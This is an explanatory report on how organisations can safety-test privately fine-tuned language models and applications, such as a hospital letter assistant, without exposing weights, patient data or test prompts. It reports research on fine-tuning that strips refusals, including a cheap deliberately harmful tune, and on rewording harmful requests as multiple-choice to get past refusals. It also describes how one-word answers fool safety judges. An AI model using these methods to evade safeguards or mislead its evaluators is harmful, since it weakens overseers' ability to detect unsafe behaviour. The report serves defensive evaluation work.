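# Safety evaluation of private fine-tuned models and applications without exposing their weights or data

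## What is being tested, and what has to stay private?

Safety evaluation of a language model means sending it requests under controlled conditions and judging whether its answers could do harm, such as by giving instructions for a weapon, a wrong drug dose or somebody's home address. Developers of large general-purpose models run such tests before release, and several independent organisations publish tests for others to use. But many organisations train a general-purpose model further on their own records and build a product around it, and published scores for the original model do not cover the result. These organisations often cannot share the further-trained model, their records or what their users type with an outside tester. The tester may also not want the organisation to read the test questions.

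### A hospital and its assistant

A hospital might want a chat assistant to help its doctors draft letters and summarise patients' histories. It could download an open-weight model, whose developer has published the weights (the billions of numbers that determine the model's answers), train it further on old patient letters, and add a chat window.

This hospital is invented, but it closely resembles a real one. The radiation oncology department at University Hospital Erlangen in Germany trained the 8-billion-weight version of Meta's LLaMA-3 on 14,479 of its own physician letters, leaving in the private details of patients and doctors (Hou, Bert and colleagues, 2025, *Fine-tuning a local LLaMA-3 large language model*).

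Such a project starts with a general-purpose model, called the base model. Usually its developer has already trained it to refuse harmful requests, although the Erlangen team chose a plainer variant that only continues text. Training the base model further on an organisation's own examples is called fine-tuning, and it produces a tuned model. Fine-tuning takes far less computing than the original training. Meta used 1.3 million hours of graphics-processor time to train the base model, while the Erlangen run took about 58 hours on hospital hardware (the paper gives two graphics cards in one place and one in another).

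The saving comes largely from a method called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. A language model keeps most of its weights in large matrices. LoRA leaves each original matrix W₀ as it is and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. Apart from a fixed scaling factor, the tuned model then computes with

W₁ = W₀ + BA

where W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is small. The Erlangen team set it to 32, so for a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 the two thin matrices together hold about 262,000 numbers against 16.8 million in the original, or 1.6%. All the trained pairs together make up the LoRA adapter. Anyone can download W₀. The adapter is the part that only the hospital has, and it contains whatever the model picked up from the letters.

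The Erlangen model had picked up the name and title of the clinic's director, which it supplied even though the input did not mention them. It also reproduced one doctor's writing habits so closely that the choice between "planned treatment" and "recommended treatment" in the input determined whether the letter reported that the patient had agreed. Five physicians rated ten generated letters an average of 2.9 out of 4 for correctness. In the worst letter, the model reported that a patient had accepted a treatment she had refused, and it made up a gynaecological examination. For a hospital, such errors are as much a safety issue as instructions for making weapons.

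Doctors use the tuned model only as part of an application, which is the whole deployed product. The application includes the model, a system prompt (standing instructions that the hospital places before every conversation), documents that the software retrieves to help with an answer, tools such as a calendar, and filters that block certain requests or replies. *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026), from Singapore's AI safety institute (AISI), makes the same distinction and concludes that complete systems need different testing from models. A filter can block a bad answer from the tuned model, and an outdated document can lead the application to give a bad answer when the model alone would have given a good one. The model may therefore be safe when the application is not, or the reverse.

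*Toward Responsible and Privacy-Preserving Generation of Inpatient Clinical Discharge Notes* describes tuned models that ran inside a hospital's own systems and wrote clinically acceptable notes, but it leaves a structured approach to safety evaluation for future work.

### The parts of an evaluator

Software developers use "evaluator" to mean a program that carries out an evaluation, but policy papers often use it to mean the organisation doing the testing. If that organisation is independent of the model's owner, "outside assessor" is a less confusing name.

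The program needs test prompts, such as "A patient's former husband is asking for her new address. Draft a reply." A harness sends the prompts to the model and collects the answers. A judge then labels each answer safe or unsafe, and the score summarizes the labels, for instance as the share of answers that broke the rules. The judge is often itself a language model that follows a rubric, a written description of what earns each mark. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, recommends checking such a judge against human judgements on a representative sample. The guidance mostly covers capability tests and leaves adversarial safety testing aside, but both kinds of testing use the same parts.

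One full-scale example is AILuminate, a safety benchmark (a fixed set of tests for comparing models) from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons (2026), the benchmark's first version contains 24,000 human-written prompts in 12 hazard categories. The harness feeds prompts to the system under test and records the responses, a group of specialised judge models classifies each response as violating the benchmark's guidelines or not, and the customer gets a readable report.

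### Who owns what, and who must not see it

The base model's weights are public, so the hospital is concerned about the adapter's weights. A company might guard its adapter as a trade secret. The hospital has a further reason to protect its adapter, because it may reveal information about patients.

Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, tested whether models tuned at a Munich university hospital would reveal patients' names from their training data. They used a memory-saving form of LoRA to tune small open-weight models on 26,306 discharge summaries. The models were trained to write follow-up plans, so the names appeared only in the input, not in the text the models had to produce. The researchers then gave each model the 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) that came just before a name in a summary, and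 checked whether it continued with that name. A model of about 1 billion weights did so once before tuning and once after. When the researchers added the first letter of the name, correct completions rose from 25 before tuning to 91 after, although both totals covered only 15 different names, and repeated training runs gave an average nearer 46. In an 8-billion-weight model, the same count fell from 83 to 48 after tuning.

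The base models had not been tuned on these summaries, so at least some of the hits look like good guesses at common names. The danger is therefore real, but it varies and is hard to predict for a particular adapter. Szep and colleagues did not release any of the weights they tuned on sensitive material. Hou and colleagues likewise could not rule out that someone might extract private information from their weights. *Recent advances in defending the privacy attacks of large language models*, a review of healthcare uses, adds that models memorise rare and unique passages far more readily than common text. The records of a patient with an unusual history contain such passages.

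At the Irish regulator's request, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy authorities, considered when an AI model counts as anonymous. It concluded that models trained with personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (EDPB 2024, quoted by the data protection lawyer Christina Varytimidou). Regulators have to decide case by case. Among other things, it should be very unlikely that anyone could identify, even indirectly, the people whose data went into the model. If an adapter tuned on patient letters fails that test, giving it to an outside assessor counts as sharing personal data under European law.

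The tuning data is the more obvious secret. The hospital's letters are about patients, so outsiders should not read them. Most safety tests do not need the letters, since a harness only sends prompts and reads answers. A subtler risk is membership inference, which means using a model to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. For a cancer department, confirming that a named person's record was included would reveal that the person had been a patient there. *LoRA-Leak* (2025) assembles fifteen membership inference methods, several of which compare the tuned model with the original pre-trained one. That comparison is easy when anyone can download the original.

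System prompts and retrieved documents also belong to the hospital, or partly to the supplier that built the application. A user who reads the system prompt learns what the assistant is instructed to refuse and can look for ways around it. Prompts can also contain information that should not be there, and the testing company LatticeFlow AI offers a check for passwords, access keys, database names and permission structures. The retrieved documents may be harmless treatment guidelines or the files of the patient under discussion.

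The conversations also have to stay private. Doctors type them, they are about patients, and the hospital stores them. An outside firm that judges the assistant's live answers has to receive those answers, and usually the questions too. Hou and colleagues gave a similar concern as a reason for running a model locally, because at the time OpenAI kept ChatGPT conversations for 30 days to check for misuse, even when users had switched off their chat history.

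The last asset, the test prompts, belongs to the outside assessor, who may want to keep them from the hospital so that the test stays valid. A model that has trained on the prompts scores too well, because it can repeat remembered answers without being any safer on other questions. This can happen by accident, for example if someone saves the test file in a shared folder and it ends up in the next year's tuning data. MLCommons points out that even developers with a policy against training on test data find it hard to keep the data out. It also cites BenchRisk, a framework for grading benchmarks, in which 26 AI benchmarks had a median score of 5 out of 100 for longevity.

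To deal with this, MLCommons commissioned more than twice as many prompts as it needed and split them into a public practice set and a hidden official set. MLCommons' *Technical Users* shows that the official judge is also private. That makes sense, because an owner who had the judge could keep adjusting a model until the judge passed its answers, whether or not a person would. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* reports that NIST, the US standards institute, also withholds its test data from developers in a programme launched in July 2026, though the first subjects are scientific and video tasks, not safety.

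### When the test runs, and how far inside it reaches

Offline evaluation runs an evaluator on a chosen set of prompts, away from live use. The hospital might send 2,000 prompts to the assistant overnight, before any doctor has access, and run the same set again after each change to the adapter. Most offline tests happen before release, but a rerun in the assistant's second year is still offline. Online evaluation scores real requests and answers while people are using the application, which engineers call inference time. (MLCommons has an "online practice test" that is offline in this sense, because "online" here refers to live use, not the internet.) Online evaluation often uses a guard model, a small classifier that labels requests or answers by type of harm.

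The choice between offline and online testing affects privacy because an online test measures real conversations, while an offline test can use invented patients throughout.

Testers can also be given different levels of access to the model itself. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, distinguish three. With black-box access, the tester sends requests and sees only the answers. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as the probabilities the model gave to possible next words. White-box access includes the weights and all the internal states. Their framework covers only closed models from frontier developers, and it ties other assets to the same levels, with system prompts visible at the grey level and the full training data at the white level. A hospital could make these choices separately. It could show an assessor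 the system prompt while withholding the adapter, or lend the adapter under strict conditions without ever releasing the training letters. Because the hospital's base model is public, an assessor needs only the adapter to have white-box access to the tuned model.

Even black-box access can reveal something about a model's fine-tuning data. *Embedding-Space Fingerprinting of LoRA Fine-Tunes* (Rane, 2026) trained 36 adapters for one small model on 18 public datasets of five kinds: medical text, code, mathematics, non-English text and creative writing. Each tuned model answered 200 bland prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine." A simple classifier then predicted the kind of data used for fine-tuning, without having been trained on any adapter from the dataset being tested. Using only the answers, it was right 64% of the time, against 20% by chance. Accuracy was 61% using internal activations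 and 42% using summary statistics of the adapter's weights. The weight statistics probably did worse because they discard much of the information in the weights, so the result is not evidence that sharing an adapter is safer than giving black-box access.

The experiment was small, so the true figure behind the 64% could plausibly be anywhere from 42% to 86%. Revealing what a model was tuned on would not embarrass a hospital whose assistant obviously learned from medical letters, but it might bother a company that had quietly tuned a model on a new line of business.

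### The AI Alliance's question

The AI Alliance is a coalition of companies and research institutions that promotes open AI development. Its *Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative* (March 2025) lists what builders of AI products want to know: where a non-expert should start, which concerns matter in their field, whether tests for those concerns exist, and how open models score on them. The last item is the owner's side of the problem: "How can I run those evaluations on my private tuned models and apps?"

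A few months earlier, the AI Alliance's *Trust and Safety Evaluations* (2024) had identified standard open-source tools for evaluation, especially at inference time, as something users lacked. The coalition launched the initiative publicly at the AI Action Summit in Paris. It planned a taxonomy of evaluations, a collection of evaluators to implement them, leaderboards showing how popular open models score, and a reference stack, which is a standard set of software for running the evaluations. According to the AI Alliance's *Announcing the Trust and Safety Evaluations Initiative (TSEI)*, a user would find the relevant tests on a leaderboard, download a ready-made configuration and run it in their own environment. The hospital could therefore test its adapter without sending it elsewhere.

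The same stack was meant to serve both offline and online evaluation, for both public leaderboards and private deployments. This was ambitious because a research tool that runs overnight and a service that scores every live answer have different speed and reliability requirements. The AI Alliance's *Evaluation Platform Reference Stack* describes the platform as still under development. The Alliance's more recent *Trust and Safety Evaluation Projects* says the current focus is on helping software developers write their own tests of AI behaviour. The initiative suggests that owners want such a stack, but it is weaker evidence that they have one.

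Running the whole test inside the hospital also suits the model's owner better than the outside assessor, who would have to bring in the secret prompts. According to Google DeepMind (2026), high-stakes external testing used to mean handing over either the prompts or the weights. The company avoids this by using an enclave, a part of a processor that encrypts what it holds in memory so that the machine's operator cannot read it. It has applied this method to its own frontier model, Gemini, but not to a small tuned model.

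The table compares that arrangement with three others. It lists who can read each asset directly, but not what someone might infer from the results. The entries apply to an owner that hosts its own model, except in the platform's row.

| Arrangement | Adapter | Tuning data | System prompt and documents | Users' conversations | Test prompts and scoring method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner runs the test | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner (the test needs none) | Owner, including any that an assessor supplies |
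| Hosting platform runs the test | Owner and platform | Owner; also the platform if the tuning happens there | Owner; also the platform if it hosts the application | Owner; also the platform if it hosts the application | Platform; the owner only if the platform discloses them |
| Live traffic is scored | Owner | Owner | Owner; also whoever runs the judge, if the owner sends them along | Owner and whoever runs the judge | No test prompts; whoever runs the judge sees the scoring method |
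| Owner and assessor share an enclave | Owner | Owner | Owner | Owner (the test needs none) | Assessor |

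## Why test a tuned model again, and do standard evaluators still work on it?

The base model's safety scores do not carry over to the hospital's tuned model, because tuning on harmless material often makes a model more willing to answer harmful requests. Nobody can yet predict the size of this change from the material. Standard evaluators still run on a tuned model, but their scores need more checking because tuning also changes the form of the answers, and judges sometimes mislabel answers in the new form.

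### Harmless tuning data can weaken refusals

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tuned two models whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests: Llama-2-7b-Chat, which anyone could download, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could tune through OpenAI's service without seeing the weights. They collected 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that Meta and OpenAI prohibited, and had GPT-4 score every answer for harm from 1 to 5. Tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten deliberately harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and made it answer nearly any harmful instruction.

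A hospital has no reason to train on such examples. But Qi and colleagues also tuned the models on ordinary public collections of instructions and helpful answers, including Alpaca and Dolly, and this also weakened refusals, though less. They warned that a well-meaning owner might trust the base model's safety training and never check the tuned model.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, examined how consistent the effect is. They tuned two small open-weight models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on 14,624 examples from versions of either Alpaca or Dolly without safety-related questions. Each run made five passes (epochs) through the data, and the researchers saved a copy of the model (a checkpoint) after each one. They repeated every run with five random seeds, which are numbers that fix the chance events in training. Including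 the control runs described below, they had 150 checkpoints.

They then sent each checkpoint the 440 requests in SORRY-Bench, a public benchmark with ten requests in each of 44 categories, from death threats to unqualified medical advice. The benchmark's judge model labelled each answer by whether it substantially fulfilled the request, and the harmfulness score is the share that did. For both models and both datasets, the score rose substantially after tuning.

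The size of the rise was less consistent. In the most extreme case, Llama-3.2-1B after four passes through Dolly scored from 0.73 to 0.82, depending on the seed. Scores also varied when the same checkpoint answered the same requests five times, generally by more for tuned models than for base models. One tuned Llama rebuked a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, but wrote it on another attempt. Temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word, also affected Llama, whose average score was always higher at 0.7 than at 0. Mistral's average showed no clear difference.

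In a smaller trial, by contrast, the harmfulness score of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini fell after tuning. Fraser and colleagues suspect that OpenAI, which hosts the model, applies its own safety measures during or after tuning. They also had to drop ten requests about political persuasion partway through because OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning.

The control tested whether the tuning process itself does the damage, whatever the content. Fraser and colleagues had Llama-3.2-1B answer the Alpaca and Dolly questions, then tuned it on its own answers, keeping the questions and procedure the same. Harmfulness ended only slightly above the base model's level and far below what the datasets' original answers had produced. After one pass through the Dolly questions, it was lower than before tuning. So the newness of the content seems to matter more than the tuning process, at least in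 this one small model. That is a problem for a hospital, which trains an adapter because its letters differ from what the base model would write.

Later work covers more kinds of data. *SafeTune* (Seth, Sadhu and colleagues, 2026), from the company Lexsi Labs, tuned four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion weights on up to five kinds of harmless material and averaged their refusal rates over seven benchmarks. Fifteen of the 16 tuned models refused less after tuning. Mathematics data lowered the average by at most 5.6 percentage points. Programming data lowered it by 0.3 points in one model and 64.5 in another, and medical data lowered it by 15.7 and 23.8 points in the two models tested. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences mean little, but the choice of random seed is unlikely to explain the wide gap for programming data.

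In a case study close to the hospital's project, Seth and colleagues tuned a 3-billion-weight Llama on 8,000 doctor-patient consultations. Its refusal rate on HarmBench, a public set of harmful requests, dropped from 87.0% to 57.5%, and it began to answer questions such as how to synthesise illegal substances. Its score on medical exam questions hardly changed, from 52.5% to 50.6%, so a hospital that tested only medical knowledge would have missed the loss of safety.

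Other studies of medical models mostly agree. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical safety benchmark of multi-turn conversations, compares two medically tuned models with the Qwen3 models they were built from. The tuned models had lower safety scores, 4.50 against 5.60 at 8 billion parameters and 4.85 against 6.40 at 32 billion. *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (2026) covers problems other than harmful requests, such as contradictory information, emotional pressure and unequal treatment of demographic groups. A medically tuned Qwen3-8B did worse than its base model on all six measures.

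Fine-tuning does not always make a model less safe. In *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), the UltraMedical models were consistently safer than their base models, while three other medical families, Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe, were less safe. A hospital should therefore expect some loss of safety, but it cannot be sure there will be one, and it has no good way to guess how large it would be.

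### Why harmless examples have this effect

Researchers have proposed several mechanisms, which partly overlap. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, argue that a tuned model still registers internally that a request is harmful, and that tuning damages the path from this signal to a refusal. They took a model that refused harmful requests and tuned it on 100 Alpaca examples. Then they measured, at each layer of the network, whether the internal state favoured words that begin a refusal or words that begin a compliant answer:

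m = (highest score of any refusal word) − (highest score of any compliance word)

If m is positive at the last layer, the model is about to refuse. In the original model, m became positive in the late layers. In the tuned model, the scores of refusal words still rose from layer to layer, but the scores of compliance words rose earlier and higher, so m stayed negative. To test whether the late layers caused the change, the researchers copied internal states from one model into the other, one layer at a time. The final layer had the largest influence on whether the model refused.

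In the worst case, a model that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with 85.7% of them after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples. Randomly chosen examples did about as much damage as examples selected for conflicting with the safety training. The damage was easy to undo, as one would expect if the internal signal survives. A few safety examples restored refusals, and making the model start its answer with a refusal phrase cut harmful compliance by 50% without retraining. LoRA gave some protection on small datasets but less on larger ones.

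Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, followed the weights during training instead. They first trained a deliberately harmful copy of the model. The difference between its weights and the original weights gave them a "danger direction", V. After each step t of harmless tuning, they calculated how far the weights had moved that way:

p(t) = (θₜ − θ₀) · V / |V|

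Here θ₀ stands for the original weights and θₜ for the weights after t steps. When Qwen3-8B was tuned on 5,000 Dolly examples, the drift p rose from 0 to 6 while the safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The drift then slowed, but the safety score fell below 1. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to expect a similar pattern. Early updates can leave the safety-relevant directions almost unchanged, but the curvature of the training objective then bends the path towards them. An adapter that passes a safety test halfway through training may therefore fail it at the end.

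The same team found that some harmless examples push the weights in the dangerous direction much more than others, which seems to conflict with Guo and colleagues' result for random subsets. Both findings may hold if almost any random subset contains enough of the worse examples. *Safety Offset Learning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on harmless examples the model would at first have refused can make it refuse less in general, though ordinary harmless data did comparatively modest damage in the paper's tests. Guo and colleagues did their detailed analysis on a model they had themselves trained to refuse, which may have been more fragile than a commercial one.

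Whichever account is right, the hospital has to test the tuned model. A filter that scans the training letters for harmful text would find little or nothing to remove, and the adapter could still weaken refusals.

### When the score itself is wrong

All these results depend on a judge labelling the answers correctly. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), from the same Canadian laboratory as Fraser and colleagues, examined this dependence more closely in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*. They tuned the chat versions of four models: Llama models with 1 and 8 billion weights, and Qwen models with 4 and 8 billion. They used LoRA with four combinations of settings, for five epochs each.

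They argued that earlier studies had chosen training settings more or less arbitrarily. An owner normally keeps the checkpoint that does best at the job the model was tuned for, so that is the checkpoint whose safety matters. Four of their five datasets therefore had answers that a program could check: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), Science10k (science questions with written reasoning), ARC (multiple-choice school science) and BoolQ (true-or-false questions about a passage). The fifth was Alpaca.

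The safety test used 1,840 harmful prompts, with 700 and 500 from two parts of the BeaverTails collection, 440 from SORRY-Bench and 200 from XSTest. Two judges labelled the answers. Llama Guard 3, a guard model from Meta, labelled them safe or unsafe, while the SORRY-Bench judge labelled them as fulfilling the request or not. A model can pass by Llama Guard's standard without refusing, for example by explaining why a plan is dangerous.

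The table gives the percentage of answers that Llama Guard labelled harmful, for the most accurate checkpoint on each task.

| Tuned on | Llama 1B | Llama 8B | Qwen 4B | Qwen 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (chat version) | 9.4 | 5.1 | 27.0 | 6.8 |
| GSM8K | 11.2 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 7.0 |
| Science10k | 10.8 | 3.6 | 14.2 | 5.7 |
| ARC | 10.7 | 6.5 | 48.7 | 35.8 |
| BoolQ | 17.1 | 7.8 | 5.2 | 7.1 |

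Measured harm fell in five of the 16 cases, and most of the rises were small. Harmfulness generally went up during the first one or two epochs and came down later. These results are milder than those of Fraser and colleagues, whose scores stayed level or kept rising with more training. Fraser's team used different data, a lower learning rate and a judge that counted every fulfilled request. The studies therefore do not directly contradict each other, but they do show how much the results depend on the set-up.

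The two large numbers in the ARC row were mostly due to a measurement problem. ARC's correct answers are single letters, and after tuning on them, the Qwen models tended to answer everything with a single letter, including requests for help with a crime. Such replies are harmless, but Llama Guard labelled many of them unsafe, probably because a harmful question followed by a lone "C" was unlike anything in its training data. Vishnubhotla and colleagues conclude that Llama Guard was classifying the models' inability to answer as unsafe behavior.

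The same fault could also make a model look safer than it is. A Llama model tuned on BoolQ replied "FALSE" when asked how to destroy the evidence of a murder. If a judge counts such replies as safe, the model looks very safe even though it hasn't engaged with the questions. The fall from 27.0% to 5.2% for Qwen 4B on BoolQ is therefore somewhat suspect.

Changing the benchmark could also reverse a conclusion. After tuning on GSM8K, the larger Llama model was safer than its chat version on the SORRY-Bench prompts but less safe on one of the BeaverTails sets. The choice of judge mattered too. For the smallest Llama model, the share of answers judged harmful sometimes fell during training while the share of requests judged fulfilled rose.

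Seth and colleagues found a larger disagreement between benchmarks. One medically tuned model refused 79.5% of the requests in HarmBench but 22.1% of those in AdvBench, another widely used set. They also tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions, and its refusal rate on a general benchmark fell only from 91.5% to 87.5%. On prompts written for lending, however, the share of answers that justified a decision by a protected attribute such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. The general benchmark did not reveal this problem before or after tuning.

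Judges have particular trouble with the subjects that private tuned models often handle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that language models are generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better at spotting explicit harm such as violence. Different judges also gave contrasting labels to the same answer. A wrong drug dose in a fluent, polite letter is probably also hard for judges to spot. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) adds that judges validated on one model's answers become less accurate on another's, because the wording differs. Tuning is meant to change a model's wording, so it may make judges less accurate too.

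### Testing the hospital's assistant

The hospital should start by testing the base model and the tuned model with the same prompts, settings and judge. A published score for the base model is a weak substitute, since its publisher probably used a different judge or temperature. If the hospital tuned a plain variant that only continues text, as the Erlangen team did, the chat version of the same model is a better reference, because the plain variant had little refusal training to lose.

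Sending the same prompts to both models also lets evaluators compare the responses prompt by prompt. Suppose that after tuning, the response changes from a refusal to a harmful answer on 40 prompts, and the other way on 10. An evaluator can read those 50 pairs of responses in an afternoon, and will learn more from them than from each model's overall percentage of harmful answers.

Repetition can measure two kinds of variation. Asking one model the same question several times shows how much its answers vary, which users will experience too. The hospital should do this at the temperature its assistant uses and, as Fraser and colleagues advise, at any other setting that users can select. Training with several seeds shows how much adapters vary when the recipe stays the same. A hospital that deploys one finished adapter can test that adapter without training others. If it retrains next year on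 fresh letters, last year's result does not cover the new adapter, even if the recipe is identical. To claim that one recipe is safer than another, the hospital needs to train adapters with several seeds for each recipe.

Before trusting any safety score, the hospital should check that the answers make sense. Reading 50 of them would have exposed the one-letter problem. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also reporting perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a separate language model (they used GPT-2, an old and small one):

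perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁) )

Here N is the number of tokens in the answer, and P is the probability that the separate model assigns to each token given the ones before it. Fluent prose has lower perplexity than disjointed text. In their experiments with Qwen 4B, checkpoints with higher perplexity also tended to have higher measured harm. A large jump in perplexity from the base model to the tuned one is a reason to read the answers before quoting the harm score. High perplexity does not prove that an answer is nonsense, since a letter full of abbreviations may have it too.

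Some prompts need rewriting in the form the tuned model handles. An assistant trained to turn notes into letters may respond oddly to a blunt question about obtaining opioids without a prescription. The tester can instead supply notes for a letter asking a pharmacy to dispense opioids to a patient without a prescription. For a model that picks from four options, the tester can make one of the options harmful. Rewriting prompts can uncover problems that the original wording misses, and Vishnubhotla and colleagues cite work in which harmful requests got past refusals when rewritten as multiple-choice questions. Scores from rewritten prompts aren't comparable with published ones, so it makes sense to run both versions.

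Finally, people should label a sample of the answers by hand. In *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), clinicians checked a sample of answers from medically tuned models, and the judge's safe-or-unsafe labels agreed with theirs 88.8% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which discounts the agreement expected from chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.73. The hospital's own doctors can do this, so the answers never have to leave the hospital.

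Besides overall agreement, the hospital needs to know how often the judge misses unsafe answers and how often it flags safe ones. If 10% of the answers are unsafe, a judge that labels everything safe agrees with the doctors 90% of the time but misses every unsafe answer.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language-model judges.

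The correction uses two numbers from the hand-labelled sample. Sensitivity is the share of truly unsafe answers that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of truly safe answers that it passes. If the true share of unsafe answers is θ, the judge will on average flag

flagged share = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

The first term counts the unsafe answers that the judge catches, and the second counts its false alarms. Solving for θ gives

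θ = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the judge flags 240 of the hospital's 2,000 test answers, or 12%, and that its sensitivity is 0.90 and its specificity 0.95. Then

θ = (0.12 − 0.05) / 0.85 ≈ 0.082

About 8.2% of the answers, or 165, are unsafe. The judge flags about 148 of those and misses 17, and it wrongly flags about 92 of the 1,835 safe answers. With these error rates, the raw share of flagged answers is too high when fewer than a third of the answers are unsafe, and too low when more than a third are. Below a third, there are so many safe answers that false alarms outnumber misses.

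The estimate is less precise than it looks, because the hospital measured the two error rates on a limited sample. Lee and colleagues give an approximate variance:

variance of θ ≈ [ f(1 − f)/n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

Here f is the flagged share, n the number of test answers, s the sensitivity and c the specificity. The doctors labelled m₀ truly safe answers and m₁ truly unsafe ones. With 100 of each, the 95% margin is about 4.9 percentage points either way. (The interval that Lee and colleagues recommend, which adds adjustments for small samples, runs from roughly 2% to 12%.)

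Nearly nine-tenths of that variance comes from uncertainty about false alarms, so the doctors would do better to label more safe answers. Under Lee and colleagues' rule for dividing the work, they would label about five safe answers for each unsafe one, which would reduce the margin to about 4.1 points. The sample also has to include answers that the judge passed, because otherwise nobody finds out what it missed.

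If the doctors instead label 200 randomly chosen answers and ignore the judge, the margin is about 3.8 points, slightly smaller than with the judge. Lee and colleagues likewise tried seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a set of human votes on which of two answers is better. None beat using all the human labels for direct evaluation, although one judge did on an easier benchmark. For a single test of a single model, an automatic judge may add little to a few days of careful reading. The judge saves work when the hospital can measure its error rates once and use them for every later test.

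That reuse is also where the correction most often goes wrong. Lee and colleagues show that the correction remains valid when the share of unsafe answers differs between the labelled sample and the test, provided that the judge's error rates stay the same. On a tuned model, they may not. Llama Guard flagged 48.7% of the Qwen 4B model's one-letter answers. To illustrate with invented error rates, a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 measured on ordinary prose would give a corrected estimate of 51%. If the judge had the same sensitivity but passed only 55% of harmless one-letter replies, the correct estimate would be about 8%. The flagged share alone doesn't show which estimate is right.

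*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) demonstrates this with real answers. Two language-model judges marked answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but one judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models' scores with a single shared set of error rates, Gemma appeared to be 33 points behind, with a 95% interval of 19 to 49 points behind, which excluded any lead for Gemma. With separate error rates for each model, the interval became too wide to be useful.

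This was a test of accuracy, not safety, and the judge was unusually bad. Fiedler scores a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is also the number the correction divides by. This score was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, compared with 0.85 in the hospital example. But a comparison of a base model with a tuned one has the same structure, and dividing by a small number magnifies any mismatch in error rates.

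Another method held up better in most of Fiedler's tests. It begins with the share of unsafe answers in the hand-labelled sample and uses the judge only to adjust it:

θ = labelled share + λ × (flagged share in the full test − flagged share in the labelled sample)

The method sets the factor λ so that the estimate varies as little as possible. When the judge is poor, λ shrinks towards zero and the estimate relies mostly on the human labels. In the biology test, the method correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points. It requires a separate labelled sample for each model.

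A score of zero can also mislead. If the judge in the hospital example flagged nothing, the corrected rate would be −5.9%, which is impossible. *Catching One in Five* (2026), on judges in live transaction systems, concludes that without independent human labels, a flagged rate of 0% puts no limit on the true rate. The judge it tested recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people had identified.

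The hospital should therefore label separate samples of answers from the base model and the tuned one, and calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each. If these values clearly differ between the models, the hospital cannot use one correction for both. Similar values make a shared correction more defensible but do not guarantee that it is safe. In a mathematics test where Fiedler found no clear difference, the shared correction still produced an apparent gap between two practically equal models. When a later adapter changes the length or format of the answers, the doctors need to label a new sample.

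## How does an owner run standard tests on its own model and application?

In the simplest method, the hospital downloads test prompts, a harness and a judge and runs them on its own machines, so nobody outside needs access to the adapter or the patients' letters. Most of this software is free. It is harder to find the places where answers can still leave its machines, and to test the whole application instead of only the model inside it.

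### Following one prompt through the network

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes ModelBench, the open-source harness for AILuminate. ModelBench would send a prompt such as "A patient's former husband is asking for her new address. Draft a reply." to the assistant, pass the answer to the judge, and save the prompt, the answer and the judge's label in a data store. Most harnesses work in much the same way.

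The harness reaches the model through a connector, a short piece of code that puts the prompt into the format the model server accepts and extracts the text from the reply. The connector often needs little more than the server's address on the hospital's network. A harness can also load the weights itself. The Language Model Evaluation Harness (lm-evaluation-harness), from the research group EleutherAI, can do either, and it can load a LoRA adapter on top of its base model, so the hospital can test the base model and the tuned model with almost the same command, leaving out the adapter for the base model.

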